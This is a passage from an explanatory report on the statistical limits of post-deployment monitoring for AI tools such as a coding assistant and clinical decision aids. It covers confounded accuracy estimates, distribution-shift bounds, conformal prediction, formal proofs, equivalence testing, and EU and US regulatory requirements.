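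Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the problem for hospital models. When the share of patients who received treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% below its true value, although the model hadn't changed. They also derive a correction. Let $P(D \mid A)$ be the share of flagged cases that end badly, $P(A)$ the share that the tool flags, and $C$ the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the tool causes. The true share of correct flags is then

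$$P(D \mid A) - \frac{C}{P(A)}$$

In the example, later failures fall from 10% of all changes to 3.88%, so $C$ is −6.12 percentage points. The formula gives 7.9% + 6.12/8.6, or 79%, which is the true figure.

The company no longer observes the 10%, because it can't see how many changes would have failed without the tool. Ansari and colleagues calculate $C$ from the treatment's effect and how much more often clinicians give it once they have the tool. This method recovered the true figures in their simulations. With real patients, it requires that no unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and who gets worse, which the data can't confirm. It also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

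A more direct solution is to withhold the tool's output at random. If the company hid the verdicts on 2% of the code changes, it would have 172 flagged changes that nobody had been warned about. From these it could estimate the share of correct flags to within about 6 percentage points, but roughly 120 more defects would get through. In a hospital, as Ansari and colleagues point out, withholding a useful warning may put patients at risk.

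This problem is easier to solve in software. A reviewer can run the assistant's original code even after someone has repaired it, whereas a doctor can't find out what would have happened to the same patient without treatment. But the company has to keep each suggestion as the assistant wrote it, because the finished project contains only the corrected version.

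## Why can monitoring not guarantee accuracy?

Suppose the company keeps every suggestion as the assistant wrote it, and reviewers check a random sample of 10,000 from last month's million and find 9,500 correct. The company might want to make any of four claims based on this result.

| Claim | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | About 95% of last month's suggestions were correct | A random sample and sound verdicts |
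| Confidence bound | Between 94.6% and 95.4% of them were correct | The same, plus a stated confidence level |
| Promise about next month | At least 93.6% of next month's suggestions will be correct | A limit on how much will change |
| Promise about one output | This suggestion is correct | Evidence about this suggestion |

The sample supports the estimate and the bound. The margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points by the usual formula. The two promises are accuracy guarantees, and reviewing more of last month's suggestions can't support them. If reviewers checked all one million suggestions, the company would know last month's accuracy exactly, but next month's could still be different.

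### How far accuracy can move in a month

How different could it be? Describe each case by its request, the assistant's output and the right answer, and call the three together $z$. Let $p(z)$ be the share of such cases last month and $q(z)$ their share next month. If $C$ is the set of cases where the output is right, then accuracy changes by

$$A_q - A_p = \sum_{z \in C} \big(q(z) - p(z)\big)$$

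This sum is largest if $C$ contains exactly the cases that have become more common. Both months' shares add up to 1, so the total of all the rises equals the total of all the falls, and each is half of the total change. Therefore

$$|A_q - A_p| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_z |q(z) - p(z)| \;=\; \text{TV}(p, q)$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the smallest share of last month's cases that one would have to replace to get next month's mix. If the company could be sure this share was at most 1%, it could subtract one percentage point from the lower end of its interval and promise 93.6%.

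The bound can be much larger than the actual drop in accuracy. In the move to Rust, Python's share of requests fell from 90% to 70%, so the distance was 0.2, but accuracy fell by only 2 points because most Rust suggestions were also correct. The pandas upgrade made 2% of suggestions wrong, so the distance was 0.02 and accuracy fell by the full 2 points that the bound allows.

The company can't measure this distance from requests and outputs alone, but it can find a minimum. Any difference in requests and outputs is also a difference in the full cases, so the full distance is at least as large. If the classifier described earlier, which predicts a request's month, has accuracy $a$ on equal numbers of requests from both months, the distance is at least $2a - 1$. Predicting "new month" for every Rust request and "old month" for every Python request would be right 60% of the time, which gives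 a minimum of 0.2. With 600 correct predictions in 1,000, the company could be 95% confident that the distance was at least 0.15.

However, the company needs a maximum to make a promise. A classifier that is right only half the time doesn't provide one, because the right answers may have changed unnoticed, as they did with the pandas upgrade. This is another form of the impossibility result in the section on estimating accuracy. Checking new suggestions would solve the problem for past months, but nobody can check next month's suggestions yet.

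A long record of stable audits can support a prediction about the next month, but only if that month is like the earlier ones, which the record can't show. Suppose twelve monthly audits have all found accuracy of at least 94%. If the same process produces the next month's result, the chance that it will be the worst of the thirteen is 1 in 13, or about 8%. A company that plans to replace its model in the second week of that month already has a reason to doubt that assumption. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were sometimes badly wrong even though OpenAI knew exactly which model it was about to release.

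A company can make some changes less likely by freezing the model, its standing instructions and the serving software. It has less control over what customers ask or when the developers of pandas release a new version. It could also offer a warranty, such as a refund whenever an audit finds that less than 93% of answers are correct. This would give the company a reason to be careful and compensate customers for a bad month, but the assistant's future accuracy would still be unknown.

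### Why an average says little about one suggestion

An average accuracy of 95% could mean that every suggestion had a 95% chance of being right, or that the assistant always succeeds on 95% of requests and always fails on the rest. An audit that checks one suggestion per request gives the same result in both cases, but in the second case, a programmer whose request is among the other 5% has no chance of a correct answer.

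The average does put a limit on the fault rate in a large slice. If the overall fault rate is $r$ and a slice makes up a share $w$ of the traffic, then the fault rate in that slice is at most

$$\min\left(1, \frac{r}{w}\right)$$

With $r = 5\%$, a slice that makes up half the traffic can have a fault rate of at most 10%, and one that makes up a tenth can have at most 50%. For a slice of 5% or less, the limit is 100%, so the average alone doesn't rule out that every suggestion in it is wrong. This applies to Hindi requests, which make up 2% of the assistant's traffic, and to any single suggestion, which makes up a millionth.

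Knowing more about the request gives a better estimate of the chance that a suggestion is correct. If the programmer works in Rust, 86% is a better starting figure than 95%. Testing the suggestion itself helps more. If the AI grader from the earlier examples judges every suggestion, 1% of all suggestions are faulty and pass, and about 92% are good and pass. A suggestion that passes therefore has a 1.1% chance of being faulty, instead of 5%. But this is still an average over all the suggestions that pass, and it holds only while the grader's error rates stay the same.

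The average also doesn't directly tell us how often a program made of several suggestions is correct. If a programmer uses 20 suggestions and their faults are independent, all 20 are correct only 36% of the time. If faults tend to occur together, the chance could be much higher. The company would have to check whole programs to find out which is closer to the truth.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

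Conformal prediction is probably the strongest challenge to the claim that past checks can't support guarantees about new cases. It provides one that is mathematical and holds for any model, but the tool has to give a list of possible answers instead of a single one.

Imagine that the company adds a feature that sorts bug reports into ten possible causes. For each report, the model gives every cause a probability. The method has three steps:

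1. **Score old cases.** Take $n$ reports whose real causes are known, and give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the real cause. A high score means that the model was badly surprised.
2. **Find a cut-off.** Choose an acceptable rate of misses, $\alpha$. The cut-off $\hat q$ is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. With 999 reports and $\alpha = 5\%$, it is the 950th.
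3. **List the answers.** For a new report, list every cause whose score is no higher than $\hat q$.

If the cut-off is 0.90, the list contains every cause with a probability of at least 10%. A report with 70% for "wrong data type", 20% for "missing value" and less than 10% for everything else gets a list of two. The guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(y_{\text{new}} \in \mathcal{C}(x_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

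where $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is the list for report $x$. The reason is the same as in the example of the thirteen audits. If the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new report's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The chance that it is among the lowest 950 is at least 95%.

This is a true guarantee about the future, but it depends on exchangeability. If the new reports come from a different distribution, the total variation bound applies again and the guarantee falls to $1 - \alpha - d$, where $d$ is the distance between the two distributions. For the reasons already given, the company can't establish that $d$ is small. The guarantee is also an average over cases. If the list contains the real cause for all of the easiest 90% of reports but only half of the other 10%, the average is still 95%.

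Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published a way to drop the assumption of exchangeability in 2021. Their adaptive conformal inference changes the permitted rate of misses as right answers arrive:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the list missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ sets the size of each step. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes the next lists longer. With a target miss rate of 5% and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005.

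Adding up all the steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

If $\alpha_t$ falls to zero or below, the list contains every possible answer and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If $\alpha_t$ reaches 1, the list is empty and always misses, so $\alpha_t$ falls. Therefore $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $1 + \gamma$, and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. This holds for any drift, even if an opponent chose every case. In the example, the average rate of misses is within 9.6 points of the target after 1,000 right answers and within about 1 point after 10,000. At 1,000 checked reports a month, reaching 10,000 takes ten months.

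This result is impressive, but the method must be given the correct answer after every case, and it controls only the long-run average miss rate. The lists can also become too long to be useful. For example, a method that listed all ten possible causes for 19 reports and none for the twentieth would miss exactly 5% of the time, but its lists would not help anyone identify the cause.

Generated code is harder still, because nobody can list all the programs that might be right. A programmer also needs one working program rather than twelve candidates of which one probably works. A company can get closer to a useful guarantee by showing a suggestion only if the assistant's confidence is above a threshold. In the 10,000 checked cases, hiding the least confident fifth might leave 60 faulty suggestions instead of 500. The company could then be confident that fewer than 1% of requests would lead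 to a faulty suggestion being shown. Timans and colleagues describe such methods as static because the company calculates the threshold once and then relies on it indefinitely, which is valid only while the distribution stays the same. If the pandas upgrade broke 2% of suggestions and the assistant was confident in all of them, the rate of faulty suggestions shown could rise from 0.6% to 2.6% of requests with the same threshold.

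The threshold can also adapt. Timans and colleagues discuss an extension of Gibbs and Candès's rule, called rolling risk control, which would raise the threshold after each faulty suggestion and lower it slightly after each good one. Over the long run, the share of requests that lead to a visible fault would approach the chosen limit or stay below it, however the requests changed. Such methods can offer a coding assistant little more than this. After a bad update, the company might meet the limit by showing almost no suggestions, and any suggestion it did show could still be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't cover faults that reviewers overlook, because a suggestion is counted as correct whenever the reviewer judges it correct.

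### Proofs about a single program

Mathematical proof can provide a guarantee about one output. Suppose the assistant writes a function $f$ that sorts a list of numbers. A programmer can state what "sorts" means and ask for a proof that a computer can check:

$$\forall x:\quad f(x) \text{ is in increasing order, and } f(x) \text{ contains the same numbers as } x$$

The proof covers every possible list, including ones no user has entered. It doesn't depend on a random sample, last month's requests or how good the assistant usually is. If the company delivered only programs with a checked proof, all of them would have the stated property, even if the assistant failed nine times out of ten.

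But the proof covers only that property. If the programmer forgot the second half of the statement, a function that always returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list counts as sorted. The proof also depends on the checking program working correctly and on an accurate description of whatever the code runs on. A proof about the two-column request needs a description of how pandas changes a table. If that description fits an older version of pandas, the proof holds for that version, but the code may fail after an upgrade.

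Some requirements cannot be stated in a form that can be proved. For example, nobody can prove that a reply to a customer is friendly, or that a summary includes what its reader cares about. Monitoring is useful here because users may reveal that the company proved the wrong property, but any guarantee comes from the proof.

### What "statistically valid" monitoring claims

In their position paper, Dolin and colleagues argue that companies should monitor clinical AI with formal statistical tests. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. Existing checks are often manual and irregular, so patients may be harmed before clinicians notice a decline in a tool's performance.

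Their proposal has two stages. The first tests whether the data have changed, and the second tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance $\tau$:

$$H_0: M_{0} - M_{1} \le \tau \qquad\qquad H_1: M_{0} - M_{1} > \tau$$

$M_0$ is performance before deployment and $M_1$ is performance after. "Statistically valid" refers to the limits on false alarms and missed changes described earlier, which hold under assumptions stated in advance. Dolin and colleagues don't claim that a monitored model is accurate. Their performance tests need correct answers, which they admit are often late, expensive or unavailable. The tests also assume that the cases within each period are independent draws from one distribution. Dolin and colleagues leave out generative models because, they say, monitoring is still unsolved even for simpler ones.

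If such a test raises no alarm, that does not show that performance is acceptable, because the test starts from that assumption and looks for evidence against it. Suppose reviewers check 200 of the coding assistant's suggestions from each of two periods and find 10 faulty ones in the first and 16 in the second. With a tolerance of 2 points, the test finds no significant fall in accuracy. But the 95% interval for the change in the fault rate runs from a drop of 1.8 points to a rise of 7.8 points, so the sample is too small to rule out a serious decline in accuracy.

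To show that accuracy has held up, the company has to reverse the hypotheses and assume a decline of more than 2 points until the evidence contradicts it. If the fault rate is really 5% in both periods, about 1,900 reviews from each would give an 80% chance of ruling out such a decline. That result would be a much better basis for a public statement than the absence of alarms because, as the section on alarms explained, a monitor that checks nothing also raises no alarms.

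Timans and colleagues show how to reverse a betting test similarly. The company bets that suggestions will be good, and each check multiplies its wealth by $1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - z)$, where $z$ is 1 for a faulty suggestion and 0 for a good one. With a limit $\varepsilon$ of 7% and the best bet size $\lambda$, about 0.31, a good suggestion multiplies the wealth by 1.02 and a faulty one by 0.71. If the true fault rate is 5%, the wealth typically reaches 20 times its starting value after about 880 checks, and the company can then be 95% confident that the rate is below 7%.

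Timans and colleagues reverse the test only for the case where the distribution never changes. This restriction matters because, if the fault rate can change, a wealth of 20 is evidence only that the rate was not above 7% at every check. It could have been 3% for most of the period and 15% by the end.

### What laws and regulators ask for

Several governments require or encourage monitoring. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must also state the level of accuracy and the measure used in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't set a minimum figure. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an ordinary coding assistant would probably fall outside it.

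Article 15 does not apply yet. Under *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the timetable. According to its preamble, late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

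A separate article covers monitoring. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies with the Act's requirements, including the one on accuracy. This is the closest the Act comes to treating monitoring as evidence of accuracy, but requiring providers to evaluate compliance doesn't mean that monitoring establishes it. In the definition quoted in the EU AI Act's *Article 72*, the purpose of monitoring is to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

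Article 72 isn't on the list of postponed provisions, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems, and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check, take effect later, so the duty probably has little practical effect for now. The original Act set a February 2026 deadline for a binding template for monitoring plans, but the amended version replaces the template with guidance, due by 2 September 2027.

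Rao and colleagues cite White House memorandum M-25-21, which sets monitoring duties for US federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use and monitor them afterward for harmful effects, with periodic human review where feasible. The monitoring must aim to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its use. An official must also sign the system's impact assessment to accept the risk. This requirement would make little sense if testing and monitoring had already proved that the system was accurate.

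The FDA has so far mostly asked questions. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that companies mainly evaluate AI medical devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asks how hospitals and manufacturers measure real performance, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they balance expert review with automation. The agency says the document is not guidance.

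The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has the same status. According to a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual representative testing of such devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of monitoring under discussion: repeating benchmarks, having clinicians review samples, and watching for drift. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty when authorising a device in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards.

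That exchange could be reasonable, but it replaces evidence gathered before anyone is at risk with evidence gathered while people are using the device. Monitoring can shorten a period of harm but can't undo harm done before the alarm. The fastest alarm described earlier needs four days to detect a jump in the fault rate to 15%, and in that time the coding assistant would make roughly 13,000 extra faulty suggestions. Programmers can repair most of those, but a patient may not recover from a wrong diagnosis. Whether the exchange is reasonable therefore depends heavily on how quickly an error does damage and whether anyone can reverse it.

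The FDA is also starting to pay for monitoring. On 3 December 2026, the healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating devices after deployment, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Marcus Schabacker of ECRI urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. His advice assumes that some devices will fail despite the monitoring. None of these laws and documents treats monitoring as proof that a tool is accurate.

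### What a provider can honestly publish

After its audit of 10,000 suggestions, the company could defend this statement:

> In November 2026, experienced programmers checked 10,000 of our assistant's suggestions, drawn at random from customers who let us read their code. They found that 95.0% were correct by our published standard (95% confidence interval: 94.6% to 95.4%). The interval accounts for sampling error but not for faults the reviewers missed. Accuracy was lower for some languages, including Rust, and may change as our software and our customers' requests change. We recommend testing each suggestion before relying on it.

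Every part of it refers to something the company did or measured. A customer can see which month, users and standard the figure covers, and a critic could repeat the audit with a new sample from the same log.

This statement overclaims:

> We monitor our assistant around the clock to guarantee 95% accuracy.

The claim doesn't specify the period, the users or the standard, so nobody could show that it was false. The word "guarantee" presents a measurement of November as a promise about every later month. A Rust programmer might take the claim to mean that the next suggestion has a 95% chance of being right, when 86% would be a better guess. "Around the clock" describes how often the company measures, which doesn't affect whether the code is correct. Even for November, 95% is the middle of the interval, so the true figure could easily have been a little lower.
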